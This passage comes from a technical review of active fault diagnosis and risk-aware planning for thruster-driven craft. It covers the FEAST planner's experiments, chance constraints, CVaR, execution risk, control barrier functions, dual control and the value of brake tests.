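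More computing time eventually corrects this only if readings can repeat. Readings on a continuous scale never do, so each simulated reading creates a new node. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, studied a version of POMCP that limits the number of new nodes. They proved, for a slightly modified form of it, that the nodes still hold one particle each and that the planner acts as if all uncertainty will vanish after one step. Such a planner assigns no value to gathering information, however long it runs. To fix this, they share particles between nodes and weight each particle by how well it explains the reading. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, instead add a small bag of weighted particles at every visit.

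Ragan's planner, *Fault Estimation via Active Sensing Tree search* (FEAST), runs the marginalised filter at every node, so the first visit to a node gives an accurate reward. Ragan, Rivière and Chung first described the method, under the name POMCPMF, in *Bayesian Active Sensing for Fault Estimation with Belief Space Tree Search*. Ragan proves that the expected reward of FEAST's plan approaches the best possible as the number of simulations N grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to (log N) ÷ N. The proof assumes exact belief updates, but an extended Kalman filter only approximates them.

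Calculating accurate rewards takes a lot of computation. A search with 100 simulations, each four steps deep, and 40 fault hypotheses needs 16,000 filter updates. The search needs less computation if some parts of the physical state don't depend on the fault, because the software then has to estimate those parts only once.

### The FEAST experiments

Ragan tested FEAST on three simulated craft. Each actuator and sensor either worked or had failed completely, with up to three faults at once. FEAST started with up to 42 equally likely fault hypotheses, including the true one. The tests had no obstacles or safety constraints, which Ragan added in a later planner.

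The baselines were random thruster firing and POMCP with the same information reward as FEAST. All three methods used the marginalised filter to update the real belief after each action, so they differed only in how they chose actions. FEAST and POMCP ran between 15 and 200 simulations before each action, except on the third craft, where FEAST ran 25 to 200. The score at each step was G multiplied by the proportion of correct diagnoses. A trial ended once one hypothesis had a probability of about 90%.

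| Simulated craft | Noise | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves along a line; 4 actuators, 2 sensors | 0.1 m | 1,000 | FEAST and POMCP about 20% ahead of random actions at the third step |
| Same craft | 0.4 m | 1,000 | Larger lead over random actions, but POMCP with 15 simulations has almost none |
| Moves in a plane; 8 actuators, 4 sensors | 0.4 m | 1,000 | FEAST ahead; POMCP no better than random actions, even with 200 simulations |
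| Same craft | 1.0 m | 1,000 | FEAST scores more than twice as high as random actions |
| Moves and turns in a plane; 10 actuators, 6 sensors | 1.0 m | 300 | FEAST well ahead of random actions; Ragan left out POMCP |

These results fit the explanation above. The simplest craft has few actions and faults, so POMCP's nodes collect enough particles to give useful rewards. On the larger craft the nodes collect too few, and planning with POMCP doesn't help. FEAST kept improving with more simulations. On the second craft with 0.4 m noise, it reached a score of 0.9 about 1.28 times faster with 200 simulations than with 100.

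The comparison with POMCP favors FEAST, because Ragan matched the number of simulations and not the computing time. A POMCP simulation follows a single state, while a FEAST simulation updates dozens of filters at every step. Ragan also ran POMCP without the remedies already published by Sunberg and Kochenderfer and by Thomas and colleagues. The results therefore show that plain POMCP is unsuitable for this task, but not that FEAST is better than every particle-based planner.

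Two studies by another group make a fairer comparison, though not on fault diagnosis. Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Rao-Blackwellized POMDP Planning*, simulated a vehicle finding its way to a target without GPS. Under the same computing limits, their planner, which computes part of the belief exactly, planned significantly better than one that uses only weighted particles. In 2026, Lee and colleagues found the same advantage in a simulated search-and-rescue task, with far fewer particles and simulations. Splitting the belief this way therefore seems worth the computation it takes in problems that allow it.

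Random firing is probably a harder baseline than real passive diagnosis, since coasting reveals nothing about a craft's thrusters. But like Kong and colleagues, Ragan didn't compare planned tests with a simple fixed one, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from planning the tests and how much from running any test at all.

Ragan also ran FEAST on a robot that floats on air bearings over a very flat floor and moves with thrusters, much as a spacecraft would. Cameras tracked its position and orientation, and software added the faults and extra noise. FEAST had 0.7 seconds to plan each action. Because the robot kept moving during that time, FEAST planned from the state it predicted the current action would produce. It identified the true fault, which shows that the method can run in real time on a physical system. Ragan gives no success rate for these runs, so they don't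 show how reliable FEAST is.

### How the estimates fail

The marginalised filter can break down numerically. In Ragan's later simulations with safety constraints, the extended Kalman filters occasionally became unstable and produced beliefs that were not valid numbers. When this happened, Ragan kept the existing diagnosis for the rest of the trial if its probability was already at least 95%, and otherwise counted the trial as a failure. Large inputs made the problem worse. One of the comparison controllers could command up to 20 times the normal thrust, and its diagnoses got worse late in the trials because the filters diverged. This is a problem for active diagnosis because larger inputs also separate the faults better.

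Rounding can also make a belief invalid. If a reading lies 40 standard deviations from a prediction, its relative likelihood is exp(−800), or about 10⁻³⁴⁷, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. If this happens to every hypothesis, step 5 divides zero by zero. Programmers can prevent this by storing the logarithms of the weights.

Errors in the model are harder to notice because the numbers still look reasonable. Suppose the drifting craft's brakes have failed, but friction that the model leaves out slows the craft by 0.3 m/s during each pulse. This is closer to the 0.5 m/s that healthy brakes would produce than to zero, so each pulse tends to push the software's estimate further toward the wrong conclusion that the brakes work. The same can happen when the true fault is missing from the software's list of possible faults.

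Friction caused problems for Ragan's robot, even on air bearings. Ragan increased the noise in the model to allow for such errors, but still had to measure the remaining friction and add it to the model before the robot performed reliably. Assuming more noise makes the software more cautious but slows diagnosis. In the two-hypothesis example, doubling the standard deviation of the predicted reading to 0.5 m/s would leave the probability of healthy brakes at 57% after the same reading, instead of 77%.

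A planner must also forecast how uncertain its estimates will be after future actions. In a linear model, the covariance V doesn't depend on the readings, so the planner can calculate it in advance. Many belief-space planners rely on this and assume that future errors will average zero. Kong and colleagues call a filter *consistent* if its prediction errors average zero and have the covariance S that the filter computes. If a filter is not consistent, the forecasts can greatly understate the uncertainty.

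*Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (Donley and Moore, 2026) studies a case where the estimator's errors are predictable. An aircraft landing on a ship pitches up to slow down, and its camera loses sight of the deck. If the estimator doesn't receive the planner's commands, it doesn't allow for this manoeuvre, so its error builds up in one direction. The covariance it reports also grows, but describes a spread around zero error. The planner could have predicted the error because it issued the command.

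When the deck comes back into view, the estimator may or may not accept the next camera reading. In one of Donley and Moore's examples, the predictable error is 2 units, and there is a one-half chance of a correction that removes 80% of it. The error afterwards is either 2 or 0.4, with an average of 1.2. The 1.6-unit gap adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.6² = 0.64 to the variance, just as the disagreement between the healthy and dead brakes did. A planner that assumes zero average error leaves this term out.

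Donley and Moore compared their planner with one that forecast only the covariance, in 16 matched sets of simulated landings. For forecasts more than two seconds ahead, the real errors were 5.7 times as large as the covariance-only planner predicted, but only 1.3 times as large as Donley and Moore's planner predicted. Their planner made eight successful landings and the covariance-only planner made six, a difference that could easily be chance in so few trials. The simulations used an artificial estimator that added errors of a known form to the true state. With a real extended Kalman filter that did not receive the commands, using the planner's information reduced the prediction loss by only 13.4%, and the benefit varied with the stage of the landing. The factor of 5.7 therefore shows how badly a covariance-only forecast can fail, but it is not typical.

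FEAST's filters do receive the commands, so they avoid this error. But they would make a similar error if a thruster were weaker than every hypothesis on the list allowed. Each firing would then push the estimated speed away from the true speed in the same direction, and the forecast covariance would not reflect this error.

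## What counts as safe when state and fault are uncertain

The marginalised filter gives a planner a belief about the vehicle's motion and its fault, but the planner still needs a rule for deciding whether a plan is safe enough. If the true state were known, the planner could check it directly against each safety limit. Each limit is expressed as a function gᵢ(x), such as the distance to an obstacle, that is negative only when the vehicle breaks that limit. The *safety function* h(x) is the smallest of the gᵢ(x), and the *safe set* contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0. When the state and fault are uncertain, h has a range of possible values, because the same command may leave the craft 5 m clear of an obstacle if its thrusters work and send it into the obstacle if they don't.

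### Four limits that can disagree

Planners mostly use one of four limits:

- A *limit on the average state* requires the expected state to lie in the safe set.
- A *limit on expected cost* gives every outcome a cost Z and requires the average of Z to stay below a threshold.
- A *chance constraint* requires P(h(x) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the risk that the operator accepts.
- A limit on *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, requires the average cost over the worst fraction δ of outcomes to stay below a threshold.

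The exact definition of CVaR uses the *value at risk*, VaR_δ(Z), which is the smallest cost z for which P(Z > z) ≤ δ. CVaR averages it over the tail:

CVaR_δ(Z) = (1 ÷ δ) ∫₀^δ VaR_τ(Z) dτ

Suppose the drifting craft has three plans. A slow bump that damages an antenna carries a penalty of 10, and losing the craft carries a penalty of 100. Clearance is negative when the craft would have travelled past the obstacle's surface.

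| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 80%: stops 3 m short | 96%: stops 5 m short | 60%: stops 5 m short |
| Bad outcome | 20%: slow bump (−0.5 m) | 4%: craft lost (−5 m) | 40%: craft lost (−2.5 m) |
| Average clearance | 2.3 m | 4.6 m | 2.0 m |
| Expected cost | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Probability of no contact | 80% | 96% | 60% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 |

The operator requires an average clearance above zero, an expected cost of at most 5, at least a 90% probability of no contact, and a CVaR of at most 20. All three plans meet the limit on average clearance, even plan C, which destroys the craft 40% of the time. Plans A and B meet the limit on expected cost. Only B meets the chance constraint, and only A meets the CVaR limit.

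A chance constraint is the right measure of risk if any contact would end the mission. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not where some bad outcomes are much worse than others. In one of their examples, the first controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At δ = 30%, the value at risk is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises value at risk chooses the second and accepts a 20% chance of a ten-billion cost to reduce value at risk by 0.01. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) favours the first controller.

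CVaR is never lower than the value at risk, so a CVaR limit implies a chance constraint on the same quantity with the same threshold. *DiffCVaR* (2026) uses this to keep a robot away from moving obstacles. Plan A passes the CVaR limit and fails the chance constraint only because the thresholds differ. Its cost never exceeds 20, but every contact counts toward the chance constraint.

Expected cost depends on the penalty assigned to a crash. If the penalty for losing the craft were 1,000 instead of 100, plan B's expected cost would rise from 4 to 40 and the plan would no longer count as safe. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) object that such penalties are arbitrary, and that the people responsible for a space mission usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure. For example,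 before the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct the trajectory by checking whether the probability of a safe landing exceeded 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

An average can also hide danger within a single belief. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) replaces the expected cost of the next step with CVaR, because the expected cost may be low even when much of the belief lies on high-cost states. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) is closer to fault diagnosis. It applies CVaR to the safety of a whole trajectory when hidden parameters affect both the dynamics and the safety margins, as a hidden fault does. None of these limits can correct a bad model. *RCSP* (2026) computes tail risk from weighted scenarios and explicitly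 claims no safety in the real environment if those scenarios are wrong.

Planning for the worst case requires no probabilities, but normally distributed noise is unbounded, so the worst case is always a crash. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose only goal was to avoid crashing would stay in the garage.

### Each step, or the whole run

A chance constraint also needs a period. Ragan applies a 90% limit separately to the belief at each planning step. If the risks at different steps were independent, a run of ten such steps would be safe with a probability of only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To keep the risk over M independent steps within δ, the risk at each step must be at most

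1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M)

For a 10% risk over ten steps this is 1.05%, so each step must be about 98.95% safe.

Vahs and colleagues prove a whole-run bound of this form, where M is the number of measurements. Their proof assumes that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. They saw no violations in their simulations and experiments, but the assumption is doubtful for fault diagnosis, because a reading that reveals dead brakes can do this.

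In practice the steps are rarely independent. With a 10% crash risk at each of ten steps, the whole run is 90% safe if the same cases crash at every step, but certain to crash if a different 10% crash at each step. *Boole's inequality* says that the whole-run risk is at most the sum of the step risks, however the steps are related, so ten steps with a 1% risk each give a whole-run risk of at most 10%. Ono and colleagues use it to replace the whole-run limit with a limit on the expected number of violations, which standard planning methods can add up step by step.

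The sum of the step risks can be far too high when the steps are close together. A craft that is near an obstacle now will probably still be near it a moment later, so the sum counts the same danger repeatedly. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) reports one set of simulated paths with a true collision probability of 1.01%. Adding the risks gave 22.67%, and treating them as independent gave 20.35%. Finer steps make the error worse, and with enough of them a planner using either calculation would reject every path. Ono and colleagues call the error small in practice, but the calculation they cite assumes independent failures, which is a poor assumption for closely spaced steps.

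Coarse steps have the opposite problem. A craft moving at 1 m/s that checks its position every 2 seconds could pass through a thin antenna boom between checks. In the tests in *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026), planners that checked safety only at discrete steps violated their chance constraints between steps more often as the environments became harder. In the most constrained environment, they never satisfied the constraints. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) addresses both problems by adding up the probability of entering collision during each interval, rather than the probability of being in collision at each instant.

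For hidden faults, the most useful whole-run measure is probably *execution risk*, which Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derive for POMDPs. It is the probability of breaking a constraint at any time from the current belief onwards:

risk from now on = risk now + (1 − risk now) × average later risk, given safety so far

The last condition matters because survival is evidence about the fault. Suppose there is a 10% probability that the craft has a fault that makes any brake pulse fatal, and that pulses are otherwise harmless. A craft that survives the first pulse cannot have such a fault, so nine more pulses add no risk. The execution risk for all ten pulses is therefore 10%, whereas treating the pulses as independent would give 65%.

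A whole-run limit can also fail if the planner replans at every step and resets the limit to 10% each time. Over ten steps it could take a 10% risk ten times, which brings the craft's chance of staying safe back to 35%. Majumdar and Pavone describe related inconsistencies, including a plan that looks unacceptable at the start but acceptable in every situation that could follow. They recommend applying the risk measure recursively, one step at a time, though they admit that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

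Limiting the probability of failure over a whole run can give a planner an incentive to deliberately let the craft fail. If the limit is 10% and rescuing the craft takes a lot of fuel after sensor readings that occur 8% of the time, the planner saves fuel by letting it crash in those cases. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid et al., 2026) reformulates the problem to remove this incentive.

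### When the average hides a fatal fault

With hidden faults, the probability in a chance constraint is an average over hypotheses:

P(safe) = Σ b(φ) P(safe | φ)

Each of Ragan's 40 fault hypotheses starts with a probability of 2.5%. A plan that is certain to crash the craft under four of them and certain to succeed under the other 36 is exactly 90% safe, so it satisfies the constraint. This means that about 90% of a large number of craft with randomly assigned faults would survive the plan, but any craft with one of those four faults would certainly crash.

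Ragan reports that the 90% limit at each step was generally enough to keep the simulated craft safe throughout 90% of runs, since it spent only a few steps near an obstacle or boundary. When every run had the same dangerous fault in the retro-thrusters, the craft stayed safe in only 62.4% to 84.9% of runs, depending on the fault type and search length. Longer searches did better, so averaging over faults explains only part of the shortfall.

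Other kinds of guarantee have the same weakness. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds on average over randomly drawn planning problems, but stresses that it does not apply to each task separately.

Diagnosis reduces the problem over time. Ragan's constraint applies to every belief the plan can lead to, including those formed after readings that reveal the fault. Once the readings point to one of the four fatal faults, that fault outweighs the other 36 in the belief. This protects the craft only if it still has a safe action when the readings arrive.

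A stricter rule requires P(safe | φ) ≥ 1 − δ for *every* hypothesis φ. It rejects the plan above and does not depend on the starting probabilities, which are often guesses. However, no plan can satisfy the rule if even one hypothesis is hopeless, such as a craft with no working thrusters on a collision course, and the rule does not rank the plans that fail. Two survivable faults can also conflict, when one requires a left turn and the other a right turn. In either case, the operator has to drop hypotheses from the rule, using probabilities or judgement to decide which.

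As a compromise, the planner can use CVaR, which here means averaging the probability of a crash under each fault over the worst 10% of the belief. For the plan above, the worst 10% consists of exactly the four fatal faults, so the result is 100%. If only one fault were fatal, it would be 25%. Majumdar and Pavone show that measures such as CVaR are equivalent to an expectation under the worst probabilities in some permitted set. For the worst 10%, that set allows each fault to be up to ten times as likely as it is in the belief. This seems a sensible safeguard when nobody knows how often two retro-thrusters fail together.

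### Checking a chance constraint from samples

A planner can rarely calculate P(h(x) ≥ 0) exactly, because the belief mixes many faults and the safe set may have a complicated shape. Ragan therefore draws 100 states from the belief and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their safety margins. The test uses *Chebyshev's inequality*, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

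P(|h − μ| ≥ λσ) ≤ 1 ÷ λ²

A collision means that h is below zero, and so more than μ below its mean. Setting λ = μ ÷ σ gives a collision probability of at most σ² ÷ μ², and the planner accepts the belief if

σ² ÷ μ² ≤ δ

For 90% safety, the average clearance must be at least √10, or about 3.16, standard deviations. If the clearance is normally distributed, 1.28 is enough. Ragan's tree-search planner adjusts this test for the limited number of samples. The adjustment barely changes the requirement at 100 samples, but with fewer than nine samples, no belief can pass at 90%.

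The Chebyshev test needs the extra margin because it doesn't assume a normal distribution, and a mixture of faults can be far from normal. Suppose the plan with four fatal faults keeps the craft 5 m from the surface under the other 36 faults and takes it 1 m past the surface under those four. The clearance has a mean of 4.4 m and a standard deviation of 1.8 m, so the mean is 2.4 standard deviations above zero. A normal distribution with those values would put the collision probability at 0.7%, but the actual probability is 10%. The Chebyshev test rejects this plan. It would accept the plan if only two of the 40 faults were fatal, so it doesn't remove the problem of averaging over faults.

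The test can also reject safe plans. If a plan leaves the craft either 2 m or 10 m clear, with equal probability, the craft never collides. The plan still fails the test because the 10 m outcome raises the standard deviation to 4 m, and the mean clearance of 6 m is only 1.5 times that. Counting any clearance above 2 m as 2 m would fix this case without changing which states are safe.

Stricter safety limits widen the gap between the two margins. The 98.95% needed at each of ten independent steps requires a margin of 2.3 standard deviations if the distribution is normal, but 9.8 under Chebyshev's inequality, which doesn't assume a particular distribution. Few plans would have that much room near an obstacle.

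Another option is to count collisions among the samples. At a true risk of 10%, four or fewer collisions in 100 samples would occur only about 2% of the time, so such a count is good evidence that a plan meets the 90% limit. Counting works less well for small risks, because at a true risk of 1%, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error as large as the risk itself. Janson and colleagues reduce this error by simulating more paths that are likely to collide and then correcting for their higher frequency. Their planner needed a few thousand simulated paths. Excluding planning that can be done in advance, it took roughly 5 to 10 seconds, which is at least half the time available to a craft 10 seconds from impact.

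Any test based on random samples can miss a rare fault. A fault with a probability of 2.5% is missing from a set of 100 samples about 8% of the time. Drawing some samples from each fault's own filter would avoid this.

### Safety as the ability to recover

A craft can be clear of every obstacle and still be unable to avoid hitting one. In the running example, a craft whose brakes have failed needs 5 m to turn away, so at 4 m no command can prevent a collision. Engineers call the set of such states a *region of inevitable collision*, and a useful definition of safety has to exclude it.

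Starek, Schmerling and colleagues (2016), in *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics*, call a state safe only if, under the worst possible environment and failures, the vehicle can reach states where it can remain indefinitely. They formalise these states as a *positively invariant set*, which the vehicle never leaves once it has entered. To show that the vehicle will be safe for all later time, the planner then needs to check only that a finite escape path is collision-free and ends in an invariant set that contains no obstacles.

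A *control barrier function* keeps a vehicle inside such a set by restricting each command. It is a safety function h whose rate of change must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γ h

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. In the running example, healthy brakes can slow the craft by about 0.25 m/s every second, so stopping from a speed v takes 2v² metres. A suitable function is h = d − 2v², where d is the distance to the obstacle. At 10 m and 1 m/s, h is 8 m. With γ = 0.1 per second it may fall by at most 0.8 m/s, but coasting makes it fall by 1 m/s. The craft must therefore brake with at least a fifth of its full strength.

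This guarantee depends on working brakes. If they have failed, the craft still issues the correct command, but h keeps falling at 1 m/s. After five seconds the craft is 5 m from the obstacle and about to lose its last chance to turn away, but h is still 3 m. Ragan tested a discrete-time barrier controller that used the average position and the most probable fault. The controller failed to keep the simulated craft safe when the assumed fault was wrong, even with a buffer around each obstacle. A controller can instead treat dh/dt as random and require the condition to hold with high probability, as *DiffCVaR* does for moving obstacles, or apply barrier functions to the belief.

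Starek and colleagues plan for failures in advance. Their simulated spacecraft approaches another one in low Earth orbit and must stay out of a keep-out zone around it. The planner uses only states from which the craft has an escape manoeuvre, which an earlier paper by Starek, Barbee and Pavone, *A Sampling-Based Approach to Spacecraft Autonomous Maneuvering with Safety Specifications*, sets out in three steps:

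1. The craft coasts until it is higher or lower than every part of the keep-out zone.
2. It fires once to enter a circular orbit at that height.
3. It stays in that orbit until it receives permission to continue, for example from operators on the ground.

The height matters because a craft in a circular orbit at the same height as part of the zone would eventually drift into it. The planner also checks that the craft could still perform the escape burn with any combination of dead thrusters up to a chosen number. Ten thrusters give 56 combinations if at most two fail and 176 if at most three fail, counting the case with no failures. Checking one combination typically takes milliseconds. The method is conservative because it rejects a state if this escape fails, even when another would work. It also assumes that the craft can always keep every thruster off, which is false if one is stuck open.

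Many planners avoid checking each combination of failed thrusters by requiring *passive safety*, which means the craft would miss the obstacle if it coasted. One check then covers every combination, but this requirement rules out approaches from which the craft could have escaped under power. *Active safety* allows those approaches, so the planner has more routes to choose from.

This comparison leaves out an advantage of passive safety for a craft with a hidden fault. Coasting requires no diagnosis, because the command is the same whichever thrusters have failed. The active check establishes that for every set of dead thrusters, some way of firing the others produces the escape burn. The right way depends on which thrusters are dead, so the craft has to diagnose the fault before it can rely on the escape. The drifting craft can't use coasting as its safe option, because coasting takes it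 into the obstacle.

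## Deciding when a test is worth its risk

A safety limit determines which tests a planner may run, but the planner still has to decide which of them are worth running. Instead of testing its brakes, the drifting craft can sidestep the obstacle with its other thrusters. This works even if the brakes don't, but it uses fuel and takes the craft off course. To decide whether to test first, the planner has to compare the benefit of knowing more about the brakes with the fuel and time the test uses and the risk it adds.

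### Dual control

In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that an action can both steer a system and give the controller information about it. He called the problem of doing both well *dual control*. Lecture slides from Lund University sum up his idea as "Control should be probing as well as directing".

*Caution* means acting less strongly because the effect of the action is uncertain. *Probing* means acting more strongly, or differently, to reduce that uncertainty before later decisions. Jacobs and Patchell (1972), in *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, concluded that a controller may need terms for both, except in the standard problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The exception does not cover a hidden loss of thrust, because the loss multiplies the command by an unknown factor.

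In principle, dynamic programming finds the right balance. If the belief is b and d decisions remain, the lowest achievable expected cost is

V_d(b) = min over u of [ c(b, u) + Σ P(y | b, u) V_{d−1}(b′) ]

where c(b, u) is the expected immediate cost of input u, the sum runs over the possible readings y, and b′ is the belief after u and y. Since b′ depends on u, the equation needs no separate term for information. A brake pulse is worth its fuel if it leads to beliefs from which later decisions cost less. At the last step there are no later decisions, so probing has no benefit and only caution remains.

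The equation is easy to write down, but solving it takes far too much computation for most systems, as Wittenmark (1995) notes in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*. The planner has to consider every sequence of commands and readings. With five possible commands and ten possible readings at each step, there are 50¹⁰ sequences over ten steps, or about 10¹⁷.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, therefore approximate the future cost around one planned trajectory. Their approximation splits the total into three parts: the cost if nothing were uncertain, a caution term and a probing term. The caution term covers uncertainty that the present input cannot remove but can make more or less costly. The probing term is

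½ Σ tr[W_j Σ_j]

where Σ_j is the covariance that will remain after the reading at step j, and the matrix W_j measures how much that remaining uncertainty will cost. A larger input usually raises the caution term and lowers the probing term.

They tested the method on a system that drifts away from its target, with two chances to push it back. The strength of the push was unknown. In one of the seven cases, the controller's initial estimate of that strength was zero, so the estimate did not indicate in which direction a push would act. Four controllers that gave too little weight to probing applied no first input, so they gained no information about the strength, and their average cost was 24.1. The best possible first input reduced the average cost to 17.6, and Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximation achieved 18.7.

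In the other six cases, a controller that allowed for present uncertainty but ignored future learning came within 5% of the optimum. It had to push anyway, and doing so showed how strong its push was. In one of these cases, the approximate dual controller did worse than a controller that treated its estimates as correct. Deliberate probing therefore matters most when ordinary operation provides no information, as when a craft is coasting towards an obstacle with untested brakes.

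### What a test result is worth

The *value of information* is the reduction in expected cost that a result makes possible. For a single decision after the test, it is

value = min over a of Σ b(φ) C(a, φ) − Σ P(y) [ min over a of Σ b(φ | y) C(a, φ) ]

where C(a, φ) is the cost of action a if the fault is φ. The first term is the cost of the best decision without the test. The second is the average cost of the best decision after each possible reading. If the same action is best after every reading, the two terms are equal and the test is worth nothing, however much it reveals. The value is never negative, because the planner can always ignore the result, but the test itself may still cost more than the result is worth.

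Suppose sidestepping incurs a loss of 10, a collision incurs a loss of 1,000, and successful braking incurs none. If there is a 50% chance that the brakes have failed, relying on them has an expected loss of 500, so without a test the craft should sidestep.

After a test, it should brake only if the probability that the brakes are dead is below 1%, because a 1% risk of losing 1,000 costs as much as sidestepping. Two pulses provide that much confidence only if the measured drops in speed average more than 0.54 m/s. Healthy brakes produce such a result 42% of the time, and dead ones about 0.12% of the time. The expected cost is

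½ (0.58 × 10) + ½ (0.9988 × 10 + 0.0012 × 1,000) ≈ 8.5

so the information from the two pulses is worth about 1.5. Perfect information would be worth 5, because the craft would then sidestep only when its brakes were dead.

The most accurate diagnosis does not lead to the best action here. If the craft braked whenever its brakes were more likely healthy than not, it would be wrong only 8% of the time, but its expected loss would be about 44. Sidestepping without any test has a much lower expected loss.

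The amount of information is a poor guide to its value:

| Case | Information gain | Cost without test | Expected cost after test | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pulse | 0.49 bits | 10 | 9.76 | 0.24 |
| Two pulses | 0.72 bits | 10 | 8.50 | 1.50 |
| Two pulses, sidestep costs 100 | 0.72 bits | 100 | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| Two pulses, collision costs 10,000 | 0.72 bits | 10 | 9.53 | 0.47 |
| Two pulses, 1% chance of dead brakes at the start | under 0.08 bits | 10 | 1.66 | 8.34 |

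Making the collision ten times as bad makes the test *less* valuable, because the craft then needs such strong evidence before relying on the brakes that it will usually sidestep anyway. In the last case, where the chance of dead brakes is 1%, the test gives the least information but is worth much more than the basic two-pulse test. Braking and sidestepping are equally good at that probability, so almost any reading will settle the decision. Heirung and Mesbah describe testing either after a monitor detects abnormal performance or as part of a periodic routine. The 1% case supports routine testing, before anyone strongly suspects a fault.

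A planner that values one test at a time can also miss a useful sequence. If each pulse uses fuel worth 0.5, the first seems a waste because its result is worth only 0.24. Together, the two pulses use fuel worth 1 and give results worth 1.5. The second pulse adds more value than the first, so tests don't always have diminishing returns. Many methods for choosing measurements rely on diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, but *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) shows that the value of information lacks it. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) explain that analysts often value tests one at a time because considering every sequence is intractable. They propose using the statistics of large samples to approximate the value of a sequence.

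The result also has to arrive in time. Suppose sidestepping takes 6 of the 10 seconds available, and each pulse and its measurement take 2 seconds. The second result arrives after 4 seconds, just in time to start the sidestep. A third pulse would raise the value to about 2.7 if time did not matter, but its result would arrive after 6 seconds, too late to sidestep if the brakes were dead. Waiting for it would therefore mean relying on the brakes whatever the result, at an expected loss of 500.

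The figure of 1.5 includes only the value of the test's information. If the brakes work, each pulse also has the benefit of slowing the craft. But a test that raises the probability of a collision by more than about 0.15 percentage points does more expected harm than its information is worth. Ragan's 90% safety limit would permit a far riskier test.

### Building the trade-off into a planner

The most direct approach gives no separate reward for information and values it only through the better outcomes it leads to later. This is correct if the planner looks far enough ahead. But if an obstacle is ten minutes away and the planner looks only 8 seconds ahead, none of its simulated futures includes the choice between braking and sidestepping, so it counts the fuel used by a brake test but not the benefit. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024)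 identifies this weakness in online planners such as POMCP, which can miss the value of information they won't use until much later.

Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, help a planner look further ahead by ignoring readings that have little effect on decisions. They compare the best plan that responds to the next reading with the best plan that ignores it. If responding improves the value by less than a chosen fraction κ, the planner does not create a separate branch for each reading. They argue that entropy alone is an inadequate measure of the value of information. They also prefer their comparison to merging similar beliefs, because very different beliefs can support the same decisions but would still get separate branches under merging. Their planner outperformed others on several simulated benchmark problems.

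They also prove that ignoring readings in this way loses at most

κ · R_max ÷ (1 − γ) · (1 − γ^d) ÷ (1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest possible reward or cost in one step, γ discounts later rewards and d is the number of steps. This guarantee is weak when one outcome is catastrophic. With a collision cost of 1,000, κ = 1%, γ = 0.9 and ten steps, the bound is about 650, while the whole brake test is worth 1.5.

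*Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (Parsi, Iannelli and Smith, 2020) adds safety constraints to this approach using *model predictive control*, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the start of each plan. The controller minimises the predicted worst-case value of an objective function, so it explores mainly where uncertainty most affects performance. It also keeps the system within its limits for every model still consistent with the data. The method applies to linear systems with bounded disturbances.

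#### Adding a reward for information

Many dual controllers instead minimise a weighted sum:

expected cost − w × information

The weight w lets a planner value information that it will use only after its search ends, but no single value of w works across the cases in the table. In the basic two-pulse case, the information is worth about 2 units of cost per bit. It is worth about 42 per bit if sidestepping costs 100, and more than 100 per bit if the initial chance of dead brakes is only 1%. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, warn that too large a weight raises the mission's cost, while too small a weight suppresses exploration.

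Some later evidence comes from *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a racing car with unknown tyre grip. With each of three positive weights on gaining information, the car spent more than 90% of the lap on manoeuvres chosen partly for that purpose. The largest weight narrowed the range of possible friction values the most, by 99.99%, but gave the slowest lap, at 81.6 seconds, compared with 77.9 seconds for the middle weight. The planner kept giving up lap time to gain information after the friction estimate was good enough for the car to drive well.

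#### Maximising information within limits

Naveed and colleagues propose a different planner, Dual-gatekeeper, which reduces uncertainty as much as possible subject to a safety requirement and a budget for the extra cost of exploring. At each planning step, it does the following:

1. It plans the mission using the midpoint of the possible parameter values.
2. It generates informative manoeuvres of several lengths and pairs each with a backup plan.
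3. It rejects a pair unless both plans pass a safety check.
4. It rejects a manoeuvre if its predicted extra cost would exceed the remaining budget.
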